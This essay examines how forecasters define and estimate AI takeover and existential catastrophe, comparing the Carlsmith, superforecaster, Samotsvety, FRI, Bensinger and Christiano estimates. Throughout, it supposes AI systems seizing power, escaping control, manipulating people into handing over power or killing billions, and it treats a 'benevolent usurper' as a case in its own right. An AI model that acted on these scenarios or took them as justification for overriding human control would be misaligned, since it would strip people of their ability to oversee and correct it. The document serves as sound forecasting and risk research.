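But if the company secretly built the AI to take over and rule well, the AI would be doing what its designers intended, even though the rest of humanity never agreed. The scenario would then not meet the high-impact failures premise, so the question of whether the AI's rule was a catastrophe would never arise.

A peaceful takeover might not cause $1 trillion of damage. Carlsmith gives that figure only as an illustration of high impact, and taking over the world surely counts as high impact. But a forecaster who took the figure literally could exclude a peaceful takeover at this step.

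The handover also fails the high-impact failures premise, because people gave the AI its power deliberately. Even if other AI systems had caused disasters in the same world, the handover wouldn't satisfy the disempowerment premise, which covers only power that misaligned systems gained by seeking it. But a handover that the AI brought about by deception would count as misaligned power-seeking even if people consented to it, because Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include manipulating politics and making people more reliant on AI.

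As a result, benevolent AI rule should have little effect on Carlsmith's 5%. The catastrophe premise lowers his estimate by 0.3 percentage points, but this doesn't show how likely he thinks such rule is, because earlier premises already exclude many benevolent futures.

### When AI power costs humans theirs

AI systems could gain a great deal of power without humans losing any. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), Adam Bales, then a philosopher at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, examines what else has to be true for humans to be disempowered. He distinguishes the power to do things from power over people. Carlsmith's argument that AI systems will seek power concerns the power to do things, since money and technology help with almost any goal. One party can gain this kind of power without reducing anyone else's. A researcher who cures cancer may get rich while the patients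 get healthier, and all of them can then do more.

Power over people, by contrast, requires someone to be subject to it, but it doesn't always disempower them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where, but with the players' consent and for their benefit. So the argument that humans will lose power because AI will gain it isn't valid as it stands.

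Bales separates three ways in which humans could be worse off:

- Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over humans.
- Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build good lives, for instance because they can't get food or shelter.
- Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over how civilization develops.

One must add claims about an AI's goals and circumstances to show that its rise would have these effects. The most important is that some systems have goals that extend over large scales and long periods, such as making as much money as possible. A system that aims only to give good advice on one stock trade in the next minute has little reason to control civilization.

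An AI also needs a reason to control people, such as wanting their labour or fearing their interference. Bales points out that this requires middling ability. A weak AI couldn't control humanity, while a very strong one might have no use for human workers and nothing to fear from them. Force must also work better than trade, which often uses fewer resources and carries less risk. But an insatiable AI could more directly take the resources that people need to live, even if humans were neither useful nor threatening to it.

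Bales thinks the case for human disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems become as capable and insatiable as Bostrom imagines, but he considers the arguments for those assumptions speculative. Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment has to cover this uncertainty about how AI power affects humans, as well as uncertainty about whether the systems can get that power.

The three categories also show why people might disagree about a benevolent usurper. Such an AI would disenfranchise humanity without incapacitating anyone, but whether it would dominate people depends on what makes power illegitimate. On one view that Bales discusses, power that someone uses for your benefit isn't domination. On another, a ruler dominates you if it could act against your interests, and an AI that nobody can overrule could do that.

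In Bales's own example, a flourishing but disenfranchised humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilization across the rest of the galaxy. He leaves it partly open whether this is disempowerment. He thinks it is hard to separate what the word means from whether the outcome is undesirable, and that the word fits better if losing a say in the wider civilization is bad.

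If Bales is right, forecasters can't cleanly separate the facts from the value judgement, as Carlsmith's last two premises require. Suppose two forecasters accept the first four premises and agree that misaligned AI then has a 40% chance of gaining permanent control, and that half of those futures would turn out well, with people contented. The first forecaster doesn't consider contented people disempowered, so she gives disempowerment a 20% chance and says it would certainly be a catastrophe. The second does consider them disempowered, so he gives disempowerment a 40% chance and says there is a 50% chance it would be a catastrophe. Both therefore put the overall chance of catastrophe at 20%. They seem to disagree seriously about the separate premises even though they expect the same things to happen.

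### The superforecasters' review

Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 to have superforecasters review Carlsmith's report. Superforecasters are generalists whose forecasts on short-term questions have scored well for accuracy. Open Philanthropy also got reviews from a dozen other people, including Nate Soares and several philosophers.

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters gave their probabilities without seeing each other's. Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. It then moved the questions to a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another, and other superforecasters added their own answers. After a last round of updates in May 2023, it took the median of everyone's final forecasts.

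The questions followed Carlsmith's wording closely. For the disempowerment premise, forecasters assumed the first four premises were true and estimated the chance of misaligned power-seeking "permanently disempowering ~all of humanity" by 2070. They then assumed this had happened and estimated the chance that it "would constitute an existential catastrophe". The questions didn't explain "disempowering" or "existential catastrophe" further.

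Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) compares the superforecasters' final medians with his original numbers. The table also includes their first-round medians.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters working alone, 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
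| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| All six together | about 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The last row gives the superforecasters' own overall estimates, which differ from the product of the medians. Multiplying the May 2023 medians gives about a 0.5% chance of full human disempowerment, as Carlsmith calculates, and a 0.2% chance of existential catastrophe. The catastrophe premise therefore lowers the risk by about 0.3 percentage points, the same as in Carlsmith's own calculation, but this is 60% of the superforecasters' disempowerment risk and 5% of his. Reporting the risk of disempowerment instead of catastrophe would more than double the superforecasters' number and barely change Carlsmith's.

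The superforecasters' product is about one twenty-fifth of Carlsmith's, and most of the difference comes from premises other than catastrophe. Their probability for disempowerment was one-eighth of his, and their probabilities for high-impact failures and catastrophe were each about 40% of his. Their higher probabilities for the first three premises partly offset this. If they had agreed with him on catastrophe, their product would still have been only 0.5%.

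### A divided answer on catastrophe

In the first round, the superforecasters disagreed widely on whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Nine of the 21 gave a probability of 95% or more, and seven gave 20% or less, including one who gave 0.1%. Four were in between, and the last forecaster's answer was either below 0.5% or 5%.

The median therefore depends on the few people in the middle, and a handful of different participants could have moved it to 95% or 50%. It fell from 76.5% to 40% in the final round, perhaps because discussion changed people's minds or because of the superforecasters who joined later.

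The forecasts divided largely by group, with a median of 20% among the AI experts and about 95% among the non-experts. A gap this wide suggests that the forecasters interpreted the question differently. The groups were too small to conclude that knowing about AI makes people less worried about losing power to it.

There are several ways for a forecaster to arrive at a low answer:

- They may expect AI systems in control to treat people well, or to create something else of value.
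- They may take "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, and think that misaligned AI would leave many people alive. A future of hostile AI rule with human survivors would then not count, though it would under Carlsmith's definition.
- They may have forgotten to assume that the disempowerment had already happened, and given the chance of a catastrophe overall.

Some answers suggest that forecasters had trouble with the assumptions. One AI expert's six probabilities multiply to about 0.007%, but they put the overall risk of catastrophe at 5%, close to the 6% they gave for the catastrophe premise. Another's multiply to 0.4%, but their overall answer was 15%. A non-expert who gave the catastrophe premise 20% put the overall risk at "20% or around 0%". These forecasters may have included catastrophes outside the six premises, but it seems at least as likely that they lost track of what they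 were supposed to assume. Others, such as the expert who gave 20% for the catastrophe premise and 0.8% overall, multiplied their numbers correctly, so misunderstanding can't explain all of the low answers.

The answers also depend on how each forecaster read "disempowerment". Anyone who applied the word only to terrible futures should have given a low probability for the disempowerment premise and a very high one for catastrophe. Some non-experts answered this way, including one who gave 4% and 100%. Forecasters who counted every loss of control would have had more reason to answer below 95% on catastrophe. The medians of 5% for disempowerment and 40% for catastrophe may therefore combine answers from people who defined the word differently.

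Carlsmith says he has shifted his views only somewhat towards the superforecasters' because he didn't find their written arguments very persuasive. He is especially reluctant to defer to them on the catastrophe premise, which he sees as largely a matter of ethics. This seems reasonable, because a good record of predicting elections doesn't show that someone is good at judging what a world without human control would be worth, and no later event will show who was right about that.

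### Catastrophe from out-of-control AGI

Good Judgment also asked a simpler question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. It asked forecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070 and to estimate the chance that humanity would go extinct, or have "its future potential drastically curtailed", because of a loss of control of AGI by 2200. The median estimate in May 2023 was 6%.

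This question requires both a loss of control and an outcome about as bad as an existential catastrophe, without mentioning disempowerment. The estimate should therefore mostly exclude benevolent AI rule. An AI that seized power and ruled well would meet the first condition, but it would meet the second only if self-government is a large part of humanity's potential. A voluntary handover to an aligned AI might not count as a loss of control.

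Open Philanthropy summarizes the question as whether AGI will cause extinction or "permanently curtail humanity's potential". This summary omits the loss of control and replaces "drastically" with "permanently", so it could include a small but lasting loss, or a disaster that people caused with AI they controlled.

The superforecasters gave a 40% chance that AGI would exist by 2070. Multiplying this by the 6% gives a 2.4% chance that AGI arrives by then and leads to such a catastrophe by 2200. That is more than twice the 1% they gave to Carlsmith's full argument. The extra 130 years may explain the difference, and the simpler question also leaves out his conditions about incentives and power-seeking.

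The number of steps may also affect the estimate. Some critics of multi-step arguments warn that people don't fully adjust to the assumption that the earlier steps are true, and that they avoid very high probabilities, which makes the product too low. Good Judgment asked the reviewers whether their multiplied result differed from what they would have estimated in one step. The six-step product was 0.2%, the direct estimate was 1% and the figure from the AGI question was 2.4%, so the form of a question can matter a lot even when its subject stays much the same.

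### The Samotsvety forecasts

Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters with strong records on public forecasting platforms. Most of its members had read or at least skimmed Carlsmith's report, and they discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. In 2022, eleven of them answered two questions that drew on the report. For each question, the group dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. This average gives more weight to very high and very low probabilities than a median does.

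The first question was about "misaligned AI takeover" by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe prevented the development of APS systems. The combined answer was 25%, and individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. For the five members who hadn't been highly involved in effective altruism before joining, the combined answer was 14%.

This question covers roughly everything up to the disempowerment premise, but not whether the outcome would be a catastrophe, so only the word "misaligned" could exclude benevolent rule. A kind AI that seized power without its designers' approval would count under Carlsmith's definition of the word, but not for a forecaster who took it to mean that an AI's aims conflict with human values.

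The second question asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI if someone develops AGI by 2070. The combined answer was 38%, or 23% for the same five members. This question includes catastrophes without a takeover and starts from a different assumption than the first, so subtracting one answer from the other doesn't give the probability of a takeover that turns out well.

The most comparable superforecaster estimate is the 6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. The Samotsvety question is broader, because it doesn't require a loss of control and has no deadline for the catastrophe. It also defined AGI by how profoundly the technology would transform the economy. These differences could account for part of the gap between 6% and 38%. Benevolent AI rule probably explains little of it, since both questions are about outcomes that destroy or drastically reduce humanity's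 potential.

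## The Forecasting Research Institute's measurable definition

The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report had to decide for themselves what "existential catastrophe" meant. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried to avoid this problem in a study it ran in April and May 2023. It defined the catastrophe by two measurable quantities, the number of living humans and the output of the world economy.

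In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. FRI recruited 11 people who were "concerned" about AI and 11 who were "skeptical". The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. In FRI's 2022 tournament, they had all given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended or approved them, and FRI expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Because FRI chose the groups for their disagreement, neither group's median represents the views of AI experts in general.

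For eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They looked for cruxes, which in this study were mostly questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the danger. One of the best cruxes they found would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair's estimates.

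### A catastrophe that people can count

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Under FRI's definition, that means either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse is unrecoverable if it begins before 2100 and at least one of these conditions then holds for a million years without a break:

- World GDP, the total value of what the economy produces, is under $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars.
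- Fewer than 1 million people are alive.

These thresholds are very low. If 8 billion people shared $1 trillion, each would have $125 a year, so an economy that small implies that most people have died.

The million years stand in for "permanent", so in practice forecasters have to estimate whether the survivors would ever recover.

The rule about causes is broad. AI counts as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believe the catastrophe wouldn't have happened without AI developments after 2022. An attack by a terrorist who used AI to design a deadly virus could therefore satisfy the rule, even if the AI did exactly what the terrorist wanted.

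Consent affects FRI's definition only when all humans choose to become digital entities. FRI doesn't count this as a catastrophe, even though no biological humans would remain.

The definition has no condition about who governs. As long as millions of people survive and the world economy stays large, AI rule does not count as an existential catastrophe, whether the AI is benevolent or hostile and whether it seized power or humanity granted it. The same is true of a permanent human regime that rules through AI, however cruel it is.

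### Why FRI moved away from Ord's definition

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had wanted to stay closer to Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In a discussion below its summary of the study, FRI explains that it couldn't find satisfying resolution criteria for this or for an unrecoverable dystopia, despite interviews and repeated exchanges with experts. Its advisers from the concerned side thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of what mattered.

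The criteria were hard to write because, to settle whether a future is an unrecoverable dystopia, a judge has to decide how good people's lives are, how good they could have been, and whether anyone can still change course. FRI made its question easier to check by counting people, which requires none of these judgments. But this also removed most of what disempowerment with survivors could add to the answer, because dystopia is the part of Ord's definition that covers such cases.

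FRI also kept the name "existential catastrophe". Its probabilities mostly exclude terrible futures in which many people survive, but readers who know the term from Ord may assume those futures are included. The AI Impacts questions have the opposite problem, because respondents could include futures in which people are doing well.

Precise numbers still left room for interpretation. One skeptic started with an estimate of 0.1%, then raised it to 0.3%, partly after realizing that a collapse before 2100 would count even if the last people died out a century or more later. While preparing for a call, the skeptic looked at the GDP condition again and lowered the estimate to 0.2%, partly because the condition implied the death of at least about 85% of the population.

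More seriously, the definition doesn't specify whose output counts towards world GDP. For a separate question about economic growth, FRI excluded production by AI "not under the control of humans", but it didn't apply this rule to the main question. Suppose a population of 50 million survives under a hostile AI for a million years, and each person produces $1,000 worth of goods a year, for a total of $50 billion a year. This future is an existential catastrophe under the definition only if the AI's own output doesn't count.

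Under the same exclusion, benevolent AI rule would count as an existential catastrophe, since an AI that nobody can overrule might do nearly all the work while people enjoyed the results. Forecasters probably didn't read the main question this way, because FRI stated the rule only for the growth question. But people's answers can change a lot when they notice such details.

One concerned participant, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Stella, did notice the rule in the growth question. Stella reasoned that growth of more than 15% in a year would mean humans had learned to control very powerful AI, and put the chance of catastrophe at 1% with such growth and 19.8% without it. Another concerned participant, Vincent, treated fast growth mainly as a sign that dangerous AI had arrived, and put the chance at 60% with such growth and 13.9% without it.

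### The main results

The table gives the group medians. The fourth and fifth rows come from a survey on a wider set of harms, and the last row comes from a question about when AI will displace humans.

| Outcome | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, first forecast | 25% | 0.10% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, final forecast | 20% | 0.12% |
| More than 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
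| At least one of six serious harms before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| At least one of the six within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI displaces humans | 2045 | 2450 |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts during the study, and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited growing political or public attention to AI. Another went from 65% to 55% after putting more weight on futures in which AI takes over but humans don't immediately die out, which they now gave a 10% chance. If FRI's question had covered takeover, this person's forecast might not have changed. Their forecast was the highest in the group both before and after, so the change didn't affect the median.

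FRI asked about the deaths of more than 60% of people to check whether the groups disagreed only about whether a few people would survive. That explained part of the disagreement. The median skeptic thought such a disaster much more likely than an existential catastrophe, which fits the skeptics' repeated argument that killing everyone is hard. But the two groups' forecasts were still far apart, at 32% and 1%, and Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups disagreed about more than whether a small number of people would survive.

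This check still measures deaths, though, and an AI could take all power from humans without killing many of them.

### Harms over a thousand years

One participant suggested that FRI also ask about a wider range of outcomes. The resulting survey grouped six of them together as bad:

- People use powerful AI to cause human extinction.
- Powerful AI causes extinction intentionally.
- Powerful AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect.
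- Powerful AI, or people using it, reduces the population to less than half its 2023 level.
- Well-being falls below 4 out of 10, mainly because people use AI to do great harm.
- Well-being falls below 4 out of 10, mainly because of AI and without people intending it.

"Powerful AI" meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. FRI measured well-being by people's ratings of their own lives, using the median country's score in a ranking like the World Happiness Report's. Bolivia was the median country for 2020–2022, with a score of about 5.7.

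The survey is much closer than the main question to a value-based reading of disempowerment. Rule by a hostile AI that leaves human survivors counts as bad if the survivors rate their lives low enough or if the AI killed more than half of humanity while taking power. Benevolent AI rule instead falls under a separate outcome, in which people use powerful AI widely and well-being is above 8 out of 10. The concerned group's median probability for this outcome by 2100 was 38%, and the skeptics' was 13.5%. The outcome doesn't depend on who is in charge, so a participant could reach 38% by imagining obedient AI tools, a benevolent AI government or some of each.

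Self-reported well-being is a weak test for a permanent regime run by humans. FRI gives a global surveillance dystopia as an example of people using AI to cause great harm, but people living under one could report high well-being out of fear, or because the regime keeps them fairly comfortable.

The two groups' totals for the next thousand years are close. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, FRI's research director, explains that the groups disagree strongly about when the danger will come. The concerned group's median forecasts for the six harms were 35% before 2100, 3% from 2100 to 2200, and 1% from 2200 to 3023. The skeptics' medians for the same periods were 7.6%, 12% and 20%.

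The skeptics' 30% is 100% minus their median forecast of 70% that none of the harms will happen. Adding their medians for the three periods instead gives 39.6%, compared with 39% for the concerned group. Medians of separate questions don't have to add up, so neither figure is the correct one. Either way, the groups look much more alike than on the main question. They might still disagree about human extinction over a thousand years, because the six harms include disasters that most of humanity would survive.

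### When AI displaces humans

Some participants and early readers wanted to discuss AI takeover because they were more worried about it than about mass death. FRI therefore asked when, if ever, participants expected to agree that AI had displaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future" and had at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023.

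The median date was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics, three of whom answered "never". FRI took "never" to mean that the person considered displacement less than 50% likely. Both groups thought powerful AI was likely by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% in the concerned group. But the skeptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might not use the AI widely.

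This question is about control, and Rosenberg and colleagues warn that not every participant would consider displacement a bad outcome. One skeptic wrote that a vastly superintelligent AI will "of course" take power, and that they would be upset in most situations if it didn't. The skeptic expected training on human data to give the AI values that favour people. A forecaster with these views can, without contradiction, give a tiny probability of existential catastrophe and a high probability that humans will lose final say.

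The concerned group's answers point the same way. Someone who puts at least 50% on displacement by 2045, and 35% on the six harms before 2100, must leave room for futures with displacement but none of those harms by 2100:

P(displacement without the six harms) ≥ 50% − 35% = 15%

The 50% and 35% are medians, so there may be no single participant who gave both answers. Some of the futures in the 15% could be bad in ways the survey missed, for instance if people lost all influence and rated their lives 4.5 out of 10. Even so, the answers suggest that many people who worried about AI thought humans could lose their place as the main force in the world without suffering any of the six harms, at least this century.

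In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) summary, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked whether displacement also includes people deferring to AI advisers who represent their interests, gradually enhancing themselves until they become artificial, or carefully choosing aligned AI successors. FRI replied that its question allows for good outcomes in which people choose to defer to AI advisers. It called the question ambiguous where humans and AI merge, and "highly imperfect" overall.

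FRI may have conceded slightly too much about advisers. Animals can't dismiss humans, so AI advisers that people can still switch off don't seem to have the power over humans that the second part of the statement requires. The statement would fit much better if people could no longer refuse the advice.

### Greenblatt's objection

Greenblatt also objected to the main definition, estimating that it covers only about a quarter of the probability he assigns to existential catastrophe from AI takeover. He expects AI to make the economy grow enormously and whoever ends up in power to keep some humans around, in which case neither of FRI's thresholds for collapse would be met. If someone who shared his view gave such a catastrophe a 40% chance, for example, they would answer about 10% to FRI's question.

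In one of his counterexamples, AI systems escape human control and violently take over the world, killing hundreds of millions or billions of people, though a fair number survive. The AIs eventually control nearly all resources but leave humans a tiny share, perhaps a billionth or a trillionth, out of slight kindness or for strategic reasons. The total is so large that even this share could support a huge population of digital people. Global GDP keeps growing, and the human population never falls below 1 million.

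Another of his counterexamples involves no killing. In it, AI systems gain some power, negotiate for legal rights, and then compete peacefully in the economy. They respect the clearest kinds of property rights, though not humanity's common claim to space. They eventually acquire most of the world's power and resources through their work.

Greenblatt admits that people may disagree about how bad the peaceful case is, since everyone alive at the time could live a full life in reasonable comfort. He counts it as an existential catastrophe because humanity loses long-run potential. The dispute is therefore about values as well as wording, since someone who cares mainly about the people alive today could accept his description of the future and still be content with FRI's definition.

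FRI's best defence is the check on mass deaths, which it had mentioned in reply to Greenblatt's earlier comment. The concerned group put the death of most people at 32%, not far above its estimate for existential catastrophe, so its members seem to think that an AI that killed billions would usually kill nearly everyone. One member argued that an AI misaligned enough to kill 60% of people would probably not care about sparing the rest. Greenblatt accepted that the concerned group seems to disagree with him on this point.

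The defence works against his violent counterexample but not the peaceful one. A takeover without killing doesn't count toward the 32%, so that figure doesn't measure how likely the participants thought such a takeover was. The early displacement dates suggest that some of them may have considered it quite likely.

FRI explained why it had moved away from Ord's definition and agreed with Greenblatt that a better question would have to define AI control of resources and power. It didn't dispute his estimate of a quarter, and said it might contact him when it wrote questions about takeover for later projects.

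### A two-part repair

During this exchange, Greenblatt suggested how to define the kind of takeover he had in mind. His suggestion has two conditions:

1. The AIs in control could easily kill or torture people if they chose to.
2. Nobody intended these AIs to be successors, or somebody did but they are importantly misaligned.

He proposes that AIs appointed by a group count as misaligned if, for example, the group would later think it would have been much better to have had better-aligned AIs or to have kept control.

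The first condition is about power, and the second is mostly about whether the AIs serve the people they took over from. The first depends only on what an AI could do if its wishes changed, so it doesn't matter whether the AI is kind. It also covers a case that FRI's thresholds miss, in which a large, wealthy population is completely at an AI's mercy.

Under Greenblatt's wording, a future in which a benevolent AI takes power without authorization counts as a catastrophe, even if people live extremely well. The AI meets the first condition because nobody could stop it from harming people, and the second because nobody intended it to be a successor. The regret test doesn't change this, since it applies only to AIs that somebody appointed.

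Greenblatt might not want this result. Elsewhere in the discussion, he describes the problem as AIs controlling most resources without representing the interests of the humans who used to be in power. A benevolent usurper arguably does represent those interests. One could extend the regret test to usurpers by asking whether the people who lost power would think it much better to have kept it. The usurper would then probably not count, unless those people cared a great deal about governing themselves.

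A deliberate, irrevocable handover to an AI also meets the first condition, but it doesn't meet the second as long as the AI is aligned and the people who appointed it don't come to regret their choice. Greenblatt's fix therefore treats the usurper and the appointed ruler differently, even though people's daily lives are the same under both.

The regret test doesn't specify whose regret counts or when, even for an appointed ruler. People might be happy with the ruler for fifty years and then regret the handover, or their grandchildren might regret a choice they had no part in. If one company appointed an AI to rule everybody, the rest of humanity might regret it even if the company's directors didn't. An AI that controls education and the news could also prevent regret by shaping what people want, so a bad ruler could pass the test.

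Both conditions are harder to check than FRI's thresholds. Nobody can safely test whether an AI could kill everyone, and a panel would have to ask people about their regrets while an AI held power over them. Greenblatt calls it unfortunate that the wording has to be so complex. A forecasting study could still use his revised definition if it relied on expert judges and accepted that they would sometimes disagree.

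### Later questions from the institute

FRI can now ask about takeover regularly through LEAP, the panel described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Computer scientists, economists, other experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer its monthly surveys about AI's future capabilities, adoption and effects. In a separate project on conditional trees, FRI links experts' forecasts about different events.

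LEAP's most recent questions on catastrophe are about deaths. In the panel's ninth wave, presented in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panelists estimated the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. They gave one forecast for a catastrophe from any source and another for one "directly caused by AI". The institute lists the wave's other topics as smaller harms from AI, losses from cybercrime, democratic backsliding in the ten largest economies and when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. The list does not include takeover or disempowerment.

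The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is about the eighth wave, which covered AI's overall impact on human society and the arrival of AGI, among other topics. The institute doesn't mention takeover or disempowerment in its introduction to that wave either.

The 10% threshold dates from FRI's 2022 tournament, which asked about both extinction and the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median AI expert in the tournament gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe of that size by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%.

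A threshold of 10% would cover more of the takeovers that Greenblatt worries about than the 2023 definition does. His violent counterexample would count if the AIs killed more than about 800 million people. His peaceful counterexample still wouldn't count, and neither would benevolent AI rule without mass deaths. A disaster directly caused by AI that killed a billion people would count even if the survivors remained fully in charge.

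Democratic backsliding is the closest of the ninth wave's topics to a loss of power, but it mainly concerns citizens losing power to other people. A country could keep its elections and courts while the important decisions passed to AI systems.

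## Forecasts that separate losing control from losing a good future

The Forecasting Research Institute couldn't find resolution criteria for how good the future will be, but a survey doesn't need them if nobody plans to score the answers. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked about value directly in a survey he sent to about 117 people. They worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university centres, or had recently left OpenAI. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021) covers the 44 who replied, or about 38%.

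Both of his questions ask how likely it is that the future's overall value will be "drastically less than it could have been". They differ in the cause:

- In the research question, the cause is "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%.
- In the intentions question, the cause is AI systems not doing "what the people deploying them wanted/intended". The median was 30% and the mean about 40%.

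Neither question mentions power. A respondent who expects benevolent AI rule should therefore answer no to both, unless they think self-government is most of what makes a future valuable. This holds even if the AI seizes the world against its developers' wishes. That would fit the cause in the intentions question, but the future wouldn't be drastically worse if the AI governed well. One respondent similarly argued that the people deploying an AI may want bad things, so the future could benefit if the AI didn't do as they wished.

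The questions also cover harms in which humans keep all their power. One respondent counted nuclear war and climate change under the question about research, because an enormous technical effort might have fixed the coordination failures behind them. Another included futures where nobody ever builds sufficiently advanced AI, since humanity may need it to get close to the best possible future.

A third respondent's answer is harder to classify. They counted as lost value futures in which AI shapes people's preferences into something arbitrary and then satisfies them, though they weren't sure this was a central example. People in such a world would be content with it, but would have disliked it if they had developed slightly differently. This scenario resembles benevolent AI rule, so a question about value doesn't fully settle how to classify benevolent rule either.

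### How much less is "drastically less"?

In a note on the research question, Bensinger told respondents to compare our future with that of a similar world that put a huge effort into AI safety, rather than with a perfect future. He gave the example of a world where ten thousand top researchers had 200 years to work on the problem.

Even with the note, several respondents said their answers depended on how they interpreted the questions, and so did a reader of *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*, a post in which Bensinger let people guess the results beforehand. Each row of the table covers one person.

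| Question | Change in interpretation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions | Leaves out shortfalls due only to a lack of advanced AI | 50% | 15% |
| Intentions | Takes "wanted/intended" literally, even if the intentions are bad | 56% | 38% |
| Intentions | Leaves out disasters whose deployers didn't care what happened | 96% | 85% |
| Research | Includes safety research done while building the AI | 15% | about 30% |
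| Research | Uses the comparison in Bensinger's note | 2.5% | 4% |

The respondents who commented aren't a representative sample, because those with high estimates left more comments. But their answers show that a question about the value of the future can be as ambiguous about causes as a question about disempowerment.

The standard of value is a bigger problem. A respondent who gave 20% to both questions found the phrase "drastically less" confusing because it could describe either a ruined world or a future far better than the present that could have been better still. The respondent tried to answer between the two readings, and said their probability would be lower for the ruined world alone.

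A framework from the research organization Forethought can help estimate how large this difference might be. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) divides the value of the future into two factors. "Surviving" is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill illustrates the framework with Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, where 100% Flourishing is the best feasible future.

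Suppose someone believes these numbers. If the surviving futures are worth 10% of the best on average, at most a fifth of their probability can belong to futures worth half the best or more, since a larger share would push the average above 10%. At least four-fifths must belong to futures worth less than half. Adding the 20% chance of not surviving gives:

P(future worth less than half the best) ≥ 20% + (80% × 80%) = 84%

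This person could answer 20% if "drastically less" means nearly worthless, and at least 84% if it means less than half as good as the best feasible future. These numbers are illustrative, but in a discussion under *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill puts his own estimate of the chance of getting locked into a near-worthless future a little below 20%. Anyone who followed Bensinger's note would reject the second reading, because more safety research wouldn't by itself produce the best feasible future.

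A question about how good the future will be avoids arguments about who is in charge, but respondents have to supply their own standard of a good future. People who write prediction markets face the same choice, and a Manifold market about an "okay outcome" from AI needs a definition of how good an outcome must be to count as okay.

### Christiano's separate numbers

In 2023, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published separate probabilities for AI takeover, mass death and a ruined future, largely because people had misinterpreted figures he had quoted on a podcast. He wanted to distinguish extinction from bad futures in general because he thinks AI systems could well take over without killing everyone. He also wanted to distinguish deaths caused by AI from deaths that happen soon after AI is developed, because AI might speed up technological change so much that something else, such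 as a more destructive war, kills people.

His three main estimates were:

- 22% for an AI takeover. This consists of 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans build and 7% for a later one by smarter systems that AI builds.
- 20% for most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.
- 46% for humanity irreversibly messing up its future within the same ten years.

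These outcomes overlap, so adding the three numbers would count some futures two or three times. Christiano put the chance that most humans die because of a takeover at 11%, and the chance that most die for other reasons at 9%. The remaining 15 points of the 46% cover other ways of ruining the future, such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments or people driving themselves crazy. The other entries in this table follow by addition and subtraction.

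| | Most people die | Most people live | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| Future ruined without a takeover | 9% | 15% | 24% |
| Total | 20% | 26% | 46% |

In Christiano's estimates, more than half of the risk to humanity's future comes from outcomes that most people survive, and slightly more than half comes from outcomes without a takeover. The chance of a takeover or mass death is 11% + 11% + 9% = 31%. He could accurately have put the danger at 20%, 22%, 31% or 46%, depending on the question.

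His estimates are less precise than they look in the table. He says the numbers have half a significant figure, and that on different days he might say 33%, 50% or 66% for the same thing, so the difference between 20% and 22% means nothing. A takeover that killed most people after the ten-year limit would fall in the "most people live" column.

The table doesn't include benevolent AI rule. Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems governing the world when humans have failed to build systems that "share our values or care a lot about helping us". If AI systems seized control but cared a lot about helping people, their rule wouldn't be a takeover in his sense, even though humans would have lost final say.

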